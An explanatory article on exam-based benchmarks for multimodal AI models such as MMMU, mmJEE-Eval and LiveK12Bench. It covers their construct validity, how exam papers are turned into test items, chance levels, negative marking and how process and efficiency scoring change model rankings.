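# Exam-based benchmarks for multimodal AI models, and whether they measure reasoning

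## What exam-based benchmarks are and what it means for one to be valid

An exam-based benchmark is a fixed set of questions from real examinations, with reference answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Since 2023, researchers have built many of these benchmarks for multimodal models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which take both images and text as input and mostly answer in text. An item is one question together with its images, any answer options and its reference answer. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right.

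The best-known set is MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding), which has 11,550 items from 30 college subjects (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023). One sample item in the paper is a transistor circuit with the instruction to find V<sub>CE</sub>, the voltage between two of the transistor's terminals. The supply voltages (5 V and 10 V) and the resistances (4 and 5 kilo-ohms) appear only in the diagram. Dividing 5 V by 4 kilo-ohms gives a current of 1.25 milliamps, and multiplying that current by the 5 kilo-ohm load gives a drop of 6.25 V. Subtracting the drop from 10 V gives the reference answer, 3.75.

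Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning. The circuit item requires all three, but marking the answer right or wrong does not measure them separately. A model that misreads the 4 as a 5 but makes no other mistake answers 5 V and gets no credit, while a model that writes nonsense and happens to end on 3.75 gets the point.

### Why exams

Yue and colleagues started from a proposed scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence, on which "Expert AGI" means reaching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a broad range of tasks. They reasoned that college exams were the natural place to begin because they test skilled adults. Older sets of questions about pictures had also become too easy. The model CogVLM already scored 85% on VQA-v2, which asks about everyday images, and 92% on the image questions of ScienceQA, which is mostly at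 elementary and middle-school level.

Exams are also a practical source of benchmark questions. Specialists have already written the questions, an examining body has often published the answers, the subjects range from physics to history, and real candidates have taken the exams. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing sources. They also point out that examiners chose those questions for their own purpose, usually to sort candidates, so a benchmark builder who reuses them has little control over what they measure.

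### Three families

Exam-based benchmarks differ in how closely they follow an actual exam, and MMMU is among those furthest from one. About 50 university students collected its questions from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary, so it mixes college exam questions with quizzes and textbook exercises. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) followed the same pattern in *CMMMU*, which has 12,012 questions in Chinese. In both benchmarks, a single score covers subjects as different as music, accounting and clinical radiology. But no examining body set either collection as an exam, so neither has a pass mark or a ranking of candidates.

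Other benchmarks draw on the exams of a single country. *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) contains 1,460 questions, in English and Hindi, from the 2019 to 2025 sittings of JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Because the exam has official marks and published cutoffs, Mukherjee and Ghosh could compare models with human candidates, and because a new paper appears every year, they could hold back the 2025 sitting as a check. *GAOKAO-MM* (Zong and Qiu, 2024) contains 646 questions from the 2010 to 2023 papers of the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. It includes only multiple-choice questions that a candidate cannot answer properly without the image, so its scores cover only part of the gaokao. *YKSBench* contains 2,047 questions from Turkey's university entrance exam. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) fits this group less closely, because its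 2,548 Vietnamese questions include driving-test and IQ-test items alongside school subjects.

The remaining benchmarks draw on exams from several countries and languages. *EXAMS-V* (Das, Hristov and colleagues, 2024) contains 20,932 multiple-choice school-exam questions in 11 languages, though *Kaleidoscope* (2025), another multilingual exam collection, reports that only 5,086 of them are multimodal. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 8,000 civil-service questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. Each question is given to the model as a single scanned image that includes the text, options and any tables.

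### Chance level

Percentage scores on these benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing, varies between them. It is 25% for questions with four options and 20% for questions with five. EuraGovExam has both kinds, and its chance level is 23.7%. The chance level is 21.6% for CMMMU and 22.1% for MMMU's validation set, the 900 questions that most published comparisons use.

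Random guessing scores only 8.3% on mmJEE-Eval, largely because of its question formats. About 27% of the questions have one correct option out of four, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. Another 28% may have several correct options, so a guesser must pick the right one of fifteen possible combinations. The rest require a numerical answer, which is almost impossible to guess. The expected score is therefore about 27% × 1/4 + 28% × 1/15, or a little under 9%.

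If a model either solves an item or guesses blindly, the share it solves is (score − chance) / (100 − chance). A score of 56.8% on MMMU's validation set would then mean that the model solved about 45% of the items. This assumption is crude, because a model that can rule out two options guesses better than blindly. But it shows why 50% on MMMU is not equivalent to 50% on mmJEE-Eval, where the chance score is different. Models can also score below chance. One of Meta's Llama models got 12.75% on EuraGovExam, and Kim and colleagues attribute such results to failures to understand the question or to give the answer in the required form.

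### From 2023 to 2026

The first exam benchmarks for language models, such as MMLU in 2020, used only text. The multimodal benchmark MMMU appeared in November 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4V, one of the strongest multimodal models at the time, scored 56.8% on its validation set. Chinese counterparts followed within three months, and GPT-4V scored about 43% on CMMMU and 48.1% on GAOKAO-MM. EXAMS-V came out in 2024 and later supplied the questions for the first edition of a shared task at ImageCLEF, in which research teams run their systems on the same data. According to *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), the 2026 edition added open questions to the multiple-choice ones.

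Scores on MMMU have climbed by about 29 points. GPT-4o reached 69.1% in 2024. AI Stats, which tracks the scores developers publish, lists GPT-5 at 84.2% in August 2025, GPT-5.1 at 85.4% that November and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus at 86% in April 2026. LLM Stats' MMMU leaderboard also ranks Qwen 3.6 Plus first among 62 models. The college seniors whom Yue and colleagues recruited scored between 76.2% and 88.6%.

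Most of the improvement in scores had happened by August 2025. The 1.8 points gained since then equal about 16 of the 900 questions, and a score near 85% on a test of that length has a standard error of about 1.2 points from random variation alone. The ranking of the top models therefore provides very little information. MMMU-Pro, a harder revision, has the same problem. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) page lists Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.64%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because results have saturated.

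### What it means for a score to be valid

There is little doubt about how many items each model got right, but it is harder to tell what these scores mean. Researchers who build tests for people have studied this problem for decades under the name of construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about a construct. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or, here, reasoning about text and images.

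The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. On this view, we can't judge whether MMMU is valid until someone says what its scores are evidence for. Messick (1995) describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*.

He called the first one construct underrepresentation, which means the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. MMMU, whose questions include images, leaves out law and linguistics because Yue and colleagues could not find enough questions with pictures. It is also 94% multiple-choice, so a model almost never has to draw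 a diagram or defend a conclusion.

The other failure Messick describes is construct-irrelevant variance, where something besides the ability being tested affects the score. It can lower scores, as when poor readers lose marks on a history test because the prose is difficult. It can also raise them. Messick's examples are clues in the wording of an item and a sight-reading test on a piece the musician has already practised. Similarly, in AI benchmarks, answer options can give away the answer to a question about a picture, and a model's training data can include an exam paper and its answers.

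As Messick said, what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Kim and colleagues found models that scored above 90% on Taiwanese and EU questions but below 30% on Japanese questions of comparable format, and they suspect that the models have trouble reading the script. A test should detect that trouble if the claim is that a model can handle scanned government documents, but the trouble is irrelevant if the claim is about reasoning.

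One way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct in the psychologists' sense and applies two of their requirements. Scores on tests meant to measure the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

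Exam benchmarks meet the first requirement only in part. Mukherjee and Ghosh report MMMU scores alongside scores on their own JEE questions. The strongest models lead on both, but the rankings agree less among weaker models. InternVL 3.5 30B scores higher than Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size, on MMMU (75.6% to 64.9%) but lower on the JEE questions (18.8% to 29.8%). Kimi VL Thinking scores 64.0% on MMMU and 9.8% on the JEE questions, barely above chance.

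GPT-5 scores 83.9% on the Indian entrance exam, the JEE, and 39.34% on the Turkish one, although *YKSBench* describes many of its problems as apparently simple for people. One likely reason is that every *YKSBench* question depends on visual information, while only 30.3% of the JEE questions require the figure. Differences in how each team ran and scored the model may also contribute. A reader who saw only the Indian score would think GPT-5 reasons about diagrams much better than a reader who saw only the Turkish one.

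Benchmark builders often skip this kind of checking. Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 expert reviewers, found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence for construct validity, and that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since agreement on a sample coded by two people was .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the shortfall is too large for coding errors to explain.

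### The inference under test

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane sets out a systematic way to check validity. He treats the interpretation of a score as an argument, a chain of inferences from what the test-taker did to what someone wants to conclude. Each inference rests on assumptions that one can test, and if an inference fails, the conclusion loses its support.

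A high score on an exam-based benchmark supports the conclusion that a model reasons well about text and images if four conditions hold. First, the score must match what the model got right, which requires correct reference answers and a reliable grader. Second, the score must carry over to new questions of the same kind, which it won't if the model saw the benchmark questions in training. Third, the model must reach its right answers by using the image and reasoning soundly, without relying on answer options that give them away or mistakes that happen to lead to them. Fourth, reasoning well on exam questions must be evidence of reasoning well elsewhere.

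Yue and colleagues argue that a strong score on their benchmark, MMMU, is necessary for expert-level AI but not sufficient, partly because such a system would also have to do tasks other than college exams.

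## How a printed exam paper becomes a set of test items

A student reading a printed exam can turn back a page to find a diagram and knows which lines are only instructions, but a benchmark needs each question as a separate record. The records in QQ-MM's *LiveK12Bench*, the public code and data for a set of recent Chinese high-school exam questions, are typical. Each one contains the question text with its formulas in LaTeX (a typesetting notation for mathematics), the figures as separate images, the reference answer, a worked solution, the number of marks, the subject and a list of topics.

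Mistakes in converting a printed question into a test item usually lower the model's score. If a crop cuts the "4 kilo-ohms" off the transistor circuit in MMMU, the model can't work out the answer, 3.75, and the benchmark records a wrong answer.

Benchmark builders divide this work between people and software in different ways. For MMMU, students did it by hand. *ViExam* (Dang, Vo et al., 2025), the first version of the Vietnamese benchmark VMMU, used software to find the questions and three native speakers to check them. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026) automated nearly everything before the final check, so that its builders could keep adding new exam papers.

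### Choosing and licensing papers

The students who worked on MMMU specialised in the subjects they covered. Yue and colleagues told them to avoid websites that forbid copying and redistribution, so copyright rules partly determined what the benchmark contains.

To build VMMU, Dang and colleagues used a crawler to download exam papers from Vietnamese education sites. These included official papers from the national high-school graduation exam, sample papers from the education ministry and mock exams from provincial education departments. They rely on an article of Vietnamese intellectual property law that permits non-commercial research use, and offer to remove any question on request. Provincial mock questions and national exam questions count equally in the VMMU score, although only the national exam has results from a full year of candidates.

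Wang and colleagues collected 200 Chinese exam papers published in 2026, mainly because models are unlikely to have trained on them. They justify using Chinese exams partly on the grounds that tens of millions of students have tested the system. But their two batches of questions date from March and May, before that year's main sitting of the gaokao in June, so these particular papers have not been tested on that scale.

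### Finding and reading the questions

Dang and colleagues first convert every file to PDF and remove the answers, which many papers print after the questions. Their program looks for phrases such as "THE END" or "ANSWER KEY" and keeps only the pages up to the first match. It then turns each page into an image at 300 dots per inch. Tesseract, an open-source optical character recognition (OCR) program, reads the text in the image and returns each line with its position. The program searches those lines for the word "Câu" ("Question") followed by a number, and cuts the page from one marker to the next. If a question continues on the next page, the program joins the two pieces vertically. It also looks for lines such as "Use the given data for Questions 1–5", because questions 2 to 5 would otherwise lose their data.

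Rules like these fail in predictable ways. If Tesseract misreads "Câu", two questions end up in one image. If the answers come under an unusual heading, they stay in the file, and the last question could include its solution.

Wang and colleagues need the text of each question, not only an image of it. They use MinerU, an open-source system that detects text blocks and figures, transcribes the text, formulas and tables, and crops the figures. They further trained its detection and reading modules on their own collection of exam papers, which improved its accuracy on complicated mathematical and chemical formulas. The result is one long text file with an image path in place of each figure.

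A language model then sorts this text into records. Its prompt includes a template describing the paper, such as that section headings give the question type and marks appear in parentheses. This method handles varied papers better than fixed rules do. Wang and colleagues say that a language model can correct minor reading errors from context, but their prompt forbids it to change any of the document's content. If the model does make corrections, it can turn a garbled exponent, which a human checker would probably notice, into a clean but wrong one that the checker might miss.

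Even strong models make transcription errors. Dang and colleagues tested four models on 210 of their questions and found an average character error rate of 6.68%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest, at 3.9%. Most of these errors are harmless, but a lost minus sign changes the answer.

### Attaching figures and answers

The LiveK12Bench parser uses the image paths in the text to assign figures to questions, and its prompt instructs it not to invent paths. This works well when a figure is directly under its question, but the parser can easily assign a figure to the wrong question when it is in the margin, on the next page or between two questions. Some questions also need several images. In MMMU, 7.4% of the items have more than one, and 3.4% have images among the answer options.

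Answers also have to be matched to their questions. Yue and colleagues asked their students to prefer questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of a textbook, so that models were less likely to have seen question and answer together. This adds a step at which someone can copy the wrong line. Only 17.6% of MMMU's items come with an explanation that would help a checker notice the mistake.

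Dang and colleagues had three native speakers verify each answer independently and accepted it only if all three agreed. They settled disagreements by discussion and by checking the original document. For LiveK12Bench, professional educators wrote the reference answers and worked solutions.

### Filtering, duplicates, tags and checks

Some exam questions stored as images contain only text. M3Exam, an earlier multilingual benchmark, has 1,817 Vietnamese questions, but Dang and colleagues found that only 116 contain a figure or table. The rest are screenshots of text. To exclude such questions, their own program looks for shapes on the page that are too large, or the wrong proportions, to be lines of text, and keeps a question only if it finds at least one such shape.

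Yue and colleagues also sorted their 13,000 candidate questions into four levels of difficulty and dropped about 10% as "very easy".

One benchmark team looked for duplicate questions by comparing their wording and web addresses, then reviewed the suspected duplicates by hand. Wang and colleagues compared the text of the questions. In a multimodal benchmark, comparing text can wrongly flag questions as duplicates, since many share a sentence such as "Which of the following statements about the figure is correct?" and differ only in the figure. It can also miss a reworded duplicate.

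Topic tags matter less for the overall score, but every breakdown by topic depends on them. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, to assign topics from the official syllabus without human annotation. Any question it mislabels will be counted under the wrong topic.

Finally, people check the result. Dang and colleagues built a tool that shows each cropped question beside the original paper. Wang and colleagues turn their records back into web pages and compare them with the originals, focusing on the formulas and clues needed to solve the problem.

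These checks apply only to questions that the software has already found. In the original ViExam pipeline, reviewers saw only images that had passed the automatic filter, so they could throw out a text-only question but could not recover a valid one that the filter had rejected. LiveK12Bench's 200 papers yielded 2,114 questions, or fewer than 11 per paper, and a full paper usually contains more. Wang and colleagues tell the parser to skip questions without solutions and later remove duplicates, but they don't report how many questions each step removed. If complicated pages are the hardest to parse, the benchmark could be visually simpler than the exams it came from.

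### Three input formats

Once the questions are stored as records, the builders have to choose a format for presenting them to the model. Three formats are common, and the LiveK12Bench code has a mode for each.

Most benchmarks, including MMMU, supply the question text and cropped figures, so the model doesn't have to find them on a page.

EXAMS-V gives the model a snapshot of each question, with the wording, the options and any figure in a single image. This saves the builders from transcribing formulas, and the model has to read the question as well as answer it. MMMU-Pro also has an image-only version.

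The third format is closest to what a candidate sees. The model gets uncropped images of the exam pages and a question number. It has to find that question, work out which figure belongs to it, read both and solve the problem.

Dang and colleagues measured the difference between the first two formats on every VMMU question. They used o3 to transcribe the text, cropped the figures by hand and ran 11 models on both formats. Every model did better with separate text and figures, and average accuracy rose from 52.89% to 60.86%. Mistral Medium 3 gained 17.3 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, rose only from 86.33% to 87.92%. Because the questions were the same, the gap comes from the format, apart from any errors in o3's transcription.

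### The full-page experiment

Wang and colleagues report a much larger loss on full pages. They chose 200 questions with difficult layouts, 50 from each of four subjects, and called them the Complex Layout Set. Some run across pages, some are far from their figures, and others have images embedded in the text. Accuracy fell by 26 to 38 points compared with "standard" input, meaning text with any cropped figures. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 87.2% to 55.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 88.3% to 60.0%.

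LiveK12Bench's "standard" and full-page scores don't come from the same questions. For all 12 models, the "standard" accuracy is identical to the model's accuracy on mathematics across the full benchmark. The full-page accuracy is for the Complex Layout Set, which also covers physics, chemistry and biology. About 80% of the benchmark's mathematics questions have no figure, so the experiment compares mostly text-only mathematics with questions that the researchers selected for being visually awkward.

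The table adds a better baseline, which is the plain average of each model's full-benchmark accuracy in the four subjects.

| Model | Published "standard" score (mathematics only) | Average of four subjects | Full pages, Complex Layout Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 | 86 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 | 83 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 83 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.9 | 80 | 45.5 |
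| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 71 | 50.4 or 38.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.5 | 80 | 56.0 |

Wang and colleagues report different full-page scores for GPT-5 in their main comparison (50.4%) and an appendix (38%). Their scores for GPT-5 mini also differ, at 42.9% and 30.5%.

Most of the gap remains after the change of baseline. Gemini 3 Pro still loses about 26 points and Claude Opus 4.6 about 28. But even the four-subject average covers the whole benchmark, and the 200 selected questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to layout. The models do badly on these pages, but it will be unclear how much of that the pages cause until someone reports accuracy on the same 200 questions with text and cropped figures. Small differences between models on this set also mean little, because a score near 55% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

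### Reading or reasoning?

Even if much of the loss does come from the pages, the model could be failing either to read the question or to reason about it.

Wang and colleagues had a panel of language models classify the errors in each model's working. On full pages, the panel put 43 of Claude Opus 4.6's errors down to misinterpreting the given conditions, 11 to unsupported assumptions and 8 to faulty deductions. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro were 44, 10 and 9. This suggests that most of the errors came from misreading, though not decisively, because the category for misinterpreted conditions also includes errors in subject knowledge.

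One example shows how hard it is to separate misreading a figure from faulty reasoning. A graph plots a car's displacement divided by time, x/t, against time t, and the question asks which statement about the car is true. GPT-5 correctly worked out from the graph that the car started from rest and accelerated at 10 m/s². At 2 seconds the car must therefore be moving at 20 m/s and have travelled 20 metres, which is the reference answer. But GPT-5 then treated the vertical axis as velocity, read off 10 m/s and chose the wrong option.

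In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as ordinary text and as images of text. They also tested a two-step version, in which the model first transcribed the image and then answered from its transcript in a separate query. If a model can't read the image, the two-step version should fail as well.

Some models can transcribe a problem from an image and solve it as text, but do much worse when they have to do both at once. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.56% when given the problems as text and 30.71% when given them as images. When it transcribed the images first and then solved the problems from its transcripts, it scored 94.77%. Across models and tasks, the share of words that a model got wrong in its transcript barely predicted its accuracy (the correlation was 0.163).

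Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models reasoning less when a question comes as an image. Most of the models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images than for text, and skipped the step-by-step working. When the researchers trained two open models on image questions paired with the working those models had produced from text, accuracy on images rose to match or exceed accuracy on text, which is good evidence that the models already had the ability.

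This explanation doesn't transfer directly to LiveK12Bench. Sun and colleagues mostly used questions without diagrams, on a clean white background. Six of their seven models were modest-sized open models, and the seventh, GPT-5.2, did about as well from images (96.51%) as from text (95.83%) on the arithmetic problems. Almost all the models Wang and colleagues tested work through problems at length by default, so they are less likely to skip the working. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than two points when Dang and colleagues gave it snapshots of single questions, so reading text from an image can't be its main difficulty on exam pages.

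On a full page, a model must also find the right question and connect it to the right figure. This seems the most likely source of any drop in strong models' scores caused by the layout, but the evidence is indirect. A two-step test on full pages, in which the model first copies out the question and identifies its figure, would resolve much of this uncertainty. For now, a low full-page score is weak evidence that a model reasons badly, and better evidence that it isn't ready to work from photographs of homework.

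### What selection does to an exam

Even a pipeline that makes no mistakes changes the exam, because it keeps some questions and drops others.

Builders of multimodal benchmarks often keep only questions with figures, which can change the mix of subjects. In LiveK12Bench, which includes questions with and without figures, mathematics makes up 36.5% of all questions but only 15.2% of those with figures, while physics rises from 18.7% to 32.5%. GPT-5 did better in mathematics than in the other subjects, so this change in subject weights alone would lower its average score from about 72% to about 70%.

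Questions with figures also tend to be harder for models. Dang and colleagues paired 210 questions with figures with 210 text-only questions from neighbouring positions in the national exam papers, where position roughly indicates difficulty. Four leading models averaged 61.19% on the questions with figures and 70.60% on the others. A model's score on the figure questions is therefore probably lower than its score on the whole paper would be.

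A question can include a figure that isn't needed to answer it. Dang and colleagues re-examined their 2,548 questions and judged that 185 could be answered from the text alone. Five commercial models averaged 85.63% on those and 65.83% on the rest.

Keeping only questions that a computer can mark removes the open-ended ones, where a candidate has to set out an argument. Multiple-choice questions make up about 70% of LiveK12Bench, so a multiple-choice version would lose 30% of the questions, and 42% of those in mathematics. The loss in marks would be greater, because the parser's instructions give multiple-choice and fill-in questions 5 marks or fewer and open-ended ones 5 to 20. If open-ended questions averaged 12 marks and the others 5, the open-ended ones, which are 23% of the questions, would carry about 41% of the marks. An exam without them can still test reasoning, but candidates no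 longer have to show it.

Removing easy questions lowers scores. If GPT-4V had answered 90% of MMMU's discarded "very easy" questions correctly, its test score would have been about 59% instead of the original 55.7%.

Selecting only some of an exam's questions can also make its pass mark meaningless. The Vietnamese driving-theory test for cars requires 32 correct answers out of 35, with no mistakes on certain critical questions. Dang and colleagues took the 367 questions with pictures from official banks of 850 questions for cars and motorcycles, and o3 answered 74.66% of them correctly. That is well below the 91.4% needed to pass, but it doesn't show that o3 would fail the real test, which also includes questions without pictures.

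## How official answer keys and marking schemes become scores

Researchers need a rule that turns each response into points. They rarely have to invent one from scratch, because examining bodies publish a good deal about how they mark, but most benchmark builders use only the simplest part of that material.

### What examiners publish

The simplest official document is an answer key, which lists correct final answers such as "C" or "3.75". Some examining bodies also publish a table of the marks given or deducted for right, wrong and blank responses. A model solution shows the working that leads to the answer. The most detailed documents list the kinds of answer that candidates give to an open question and show which ones examiners accept.

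Wang and colleagues compared LiveK12Bench with seven earlier benchmarks. Six of the seven include worked solutions, but only one, K12Vista, scores a model's working as well as its final answer. The others report accuracy alone, so a question worth 12 marks on the exam paper counts the same as one worth 5. Scoring only the final answer is practical because a program can compare two letters or numbers without judging the quality of an answer.

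### One question, two scores

A LiveK12Bench question that GPT-5 left unfinished shows what an accuracy score doesn't measure. A flowerbed is shaped like a slice of a ring, with an outer radius twice the inner radius, a perimeter of 2l and a central angle of α. Part 1 asks for the distance from the midpoint of the outer arc to the straight line joining the arc's ends when α is 2 radians. Part 2 asks for the α that gives the largest area, and for that area.

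GPT-5 matched the reference answer to part 1, ½(1 − cos 1). In part 2 it correctly derived the area as 6l²/(9α + 12 + 4/α) and had started to apply the inequality that gives the maximum (l²/4, at α = 2/3) when it ran out of time. If the question is marked as a single item, the response is wrong and scores 0. If the question carries 12 marks, split equally between the parts, it scores 6. An examiner who gives marks for steps would probably award more, because GPT-5 had done most of part 2.

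The reference answer to part 1 is correct only if l equals 1, which the question doesn't specify. GPT-5 happened to assume that l = 1. A model that answered ½l(1 − cos 1) would be right but could lose the marks under a strict comparison with the key.

### Negative marking

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and accuracy ignores this too. mmJEE-Eval, which Mukherjee and Ghosh built from India's JEE Advanced exam, reports both accuracy and official marks. Its 1,460 questions, in English and Hindi, are split almost evenly between physics, chemistry and mathematics. Mukherjee and Ghosh drew boxes around the questions by hand, after automatic tools failed, and gave each one to the models as a screenshot.

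Not every JEE Advanced paper has an official answer key, so one benchmark combined the official keys with answers from five coaching institutes and took the majority answer. All the sources agreed on 1,326 questions. They disagreed most often on numerical questions, where the official key accepts a range of values but an institute may give only one. Replacing a range with a single value can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. In a pendulum problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated a kinetic energy of 0.162 joules, which is exactly right, but the scoring program rejected it because the reference answer was 0.16.

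The 2025 exam had two papers worth 360 marks in total, with these rules:

| Question type | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | +3 | none | −1 | 0 |
| One or more correct options | +4 | +1 to +3 | −2 | 0 |
| Numerical answer | +4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Matching | +4 | none | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a candidate's chosen answer to a question with one correct option has a probability p of being right. Answering earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 marks on average, and leaving the question blank earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than one in four. A blind guess among four options earns 0 on average, while a candidate who rules out one wrong option and guesses among the rest gains a third of a mark on average. The total therefore depends on what candidates know and on how well they judge when to leave a question blank.

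Numerical questions carry no penalty for wrong answers, so a candidate should always answer them. On matching questions, a candidate gains marks on average by answering whenever the chance of being right is above one in five, which includes a blind guess among four options.

JEE (Advanced) (2025) gives partial marks on questions with one or more correct options. If all four options are correct, for example, a candidate who chooses only three earns +3, and JEE (Advanced) (2026) keeps that rule. A selection that includes any wrong option scores −2. Suppose a candidate is certain that A and B are correct and C is wrong, but is unsure about D. Including D earns 4 marks if it is correct and −2 if it isn't. Leaving it out earns 2 marks if D is correct, because the selection is incomplete, and 4 if it isn't. The candidate should therefore include D only if it has more than a three-in-four chance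 of being correct. Accuracy counts an incomplete selection and one with a wrong option as equally wrong, although in this example the examiners would award +2 for the first and −2 for the second.

### Can models abstain?

Mukherjee and Ghosh didn't let the models leave a question blank. Their prompt for questions with one correct option tells the model to choose exactly one. They added abstention afterwards by asking each question ten times and submitting an answer only if it came up often enough. For GPT-5 on questions with one correct option, the threshold was 35% of the attempts.

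The table shows results for some of the models tested, all from 2025. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from the project's leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy on 2025 questions (%) | Marks (% of 360) | Marks with abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.3 | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 12.4 | −5.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.1 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.8 | 49.7 | 52.7 |
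| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| o3 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.4 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Random guessing gets 9.3% of the questions right but a negative total score. The expected loss comes from the questions that can have more than one correct option, since most random combinations of options include a wrong one.

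Ranking models by marks instead of accuracy can also change their order. o3 was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5 mini but earned 240 marks to GPT-5 mini's 255. Perhaps more of o3's mistakes were on questions with penalties or on questions that carry more marks; the totals don't show which. The accuracy gap is well within the variation between runs, and the marks have no error bars, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 mini is better at the exam.

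Among the strong models, abstention helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most, adding 31 marks to its total. It added only 4 for GPT-5 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mukherjee and Ghosh interpret the small gains of most strong models as a sign of good calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But the gains also include the advantage of submitting the most common of ten answers instead of answering once, which doesn't depend on abstaining. A fairer test of abstention would use the most common answer in both cases and compare the marks with and without the threshold.

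If the share of attempts agreeing on an answer equalled its chance of being right, the best threshold would be the 25% derived above. GPT-5's best threshold was 35%, which suggests that it was right less than a quarter of the time when only three attempts in ten agreed, though with so few questions this could be noise. If Mukherjee and Ghosh chose each model's threshold using the same 2025 questions they scored it on, the marks with abstention are slightly too high.

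### Credit for working

JEE Advanced gives no marks for working, because candidates submit only final answers. Wang and colleagues wanted LiveK12Bench to credit both working and partly correct answers, so they wrote their own marking rule.

The rule starts from V, the number of marks that the exam paper gives the question. The outcome mark, O, is the share of V that the model earns for correct parts, with every part counting equally. The process mark, P, is V minus 3 for each type of error in the working. There are three types: misreading the given conditions, making unsupported assumptions and drawing faulty deductions. The exam score for the question is

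0.5 × P × (O/V) + 0.5 × O.

If a model answers a 12-mark question correctly but makes one type of error in its working, P is 12 − 3 = 9 and O is 12, so the score is 0.5 × 9 × 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 10.5. If it gets half the parts right and makes two types of error, P is 12 − 6 = 6 and O is 6, so the score is 0.5 × 6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5.

The process mark can reduce the credit for a right answer but can't add credit for a wrong one. If every part is wrong, O is 0 and the score is 0, however good the working was. An examiner who gives marks for method would be more lenient here. GPT-5's nearly finished work on part 2 of the flowerbed question earns nothing, so even with no errors in its working, its score would be 6 out of 12, the same as for counting correct parts alone.

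Only V comes from the examiners. Wang and colleagues chose the three error types, the 3-mark penalty, the equal split between parts and the equal weighting of process and outcome. Other choices would be just as defensible. With a penalty of 1 mark, for example, the fully correct answer above would score 11.5.

A fixed penalty also takes a larger share of the marks on questions with few marks. A right answer to a 5-mark question with one type of error scores 3.5, a loss of 30%, compared with 12.5% on the 12-mark question. With all three types of error, P falls to −4 and the right answer scores 0.5. Most of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice and carry few marks. On an ordinary paper, a student who ticks the right letter gets every mark, whatever their reasoning. Wang and colleagues' exam score is therefore stricter than the exam on these questions. This helps detect lucky guesses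 but makes the score a poor estimate of what a model would get in the exam.

The rule separates models with similar accuracy. In biology, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B had accuracies of 88.0% and 86.7%, but exam scores of 75.9 and 55.3. A panel of language models looks for the errors, so how far the gap can be trusted depends on how reliably the panel finds them.

### GPT-5's fall from 79 to 53

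Wang and colleagues also measure efficiency, as a stand-in for an exam's time limit, in two ways. The first multiplies the credit for each right answer by 1 + 0.15 × ln(4096/length), where length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generated. A right answer therefore earns about 10% more credit at 2,048 tokens and about 10% less at 8,192. The second caps the length of the response. With a cap of about 3,200 tokens on a set of long problems, most models' accuracy fell to roughly half.

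Their headline result is that GPT-5's score falls from 79 to 53 out of 100 when process and efficiency both count. It is hard to tell how they reached these figures. The exam-score formula has no term for efficiency, and the scores they report for each subject show a smaller fall:

| GPT-5 | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy adjusted for length | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.7 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
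| Physics | 70.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Chemistry | 59.3 | 57.6 | 44.2 |
| Biology | 71.6 | 70.3 | 53.7 |
| Plain average | 71.1 | 70.4 | 64.0 |

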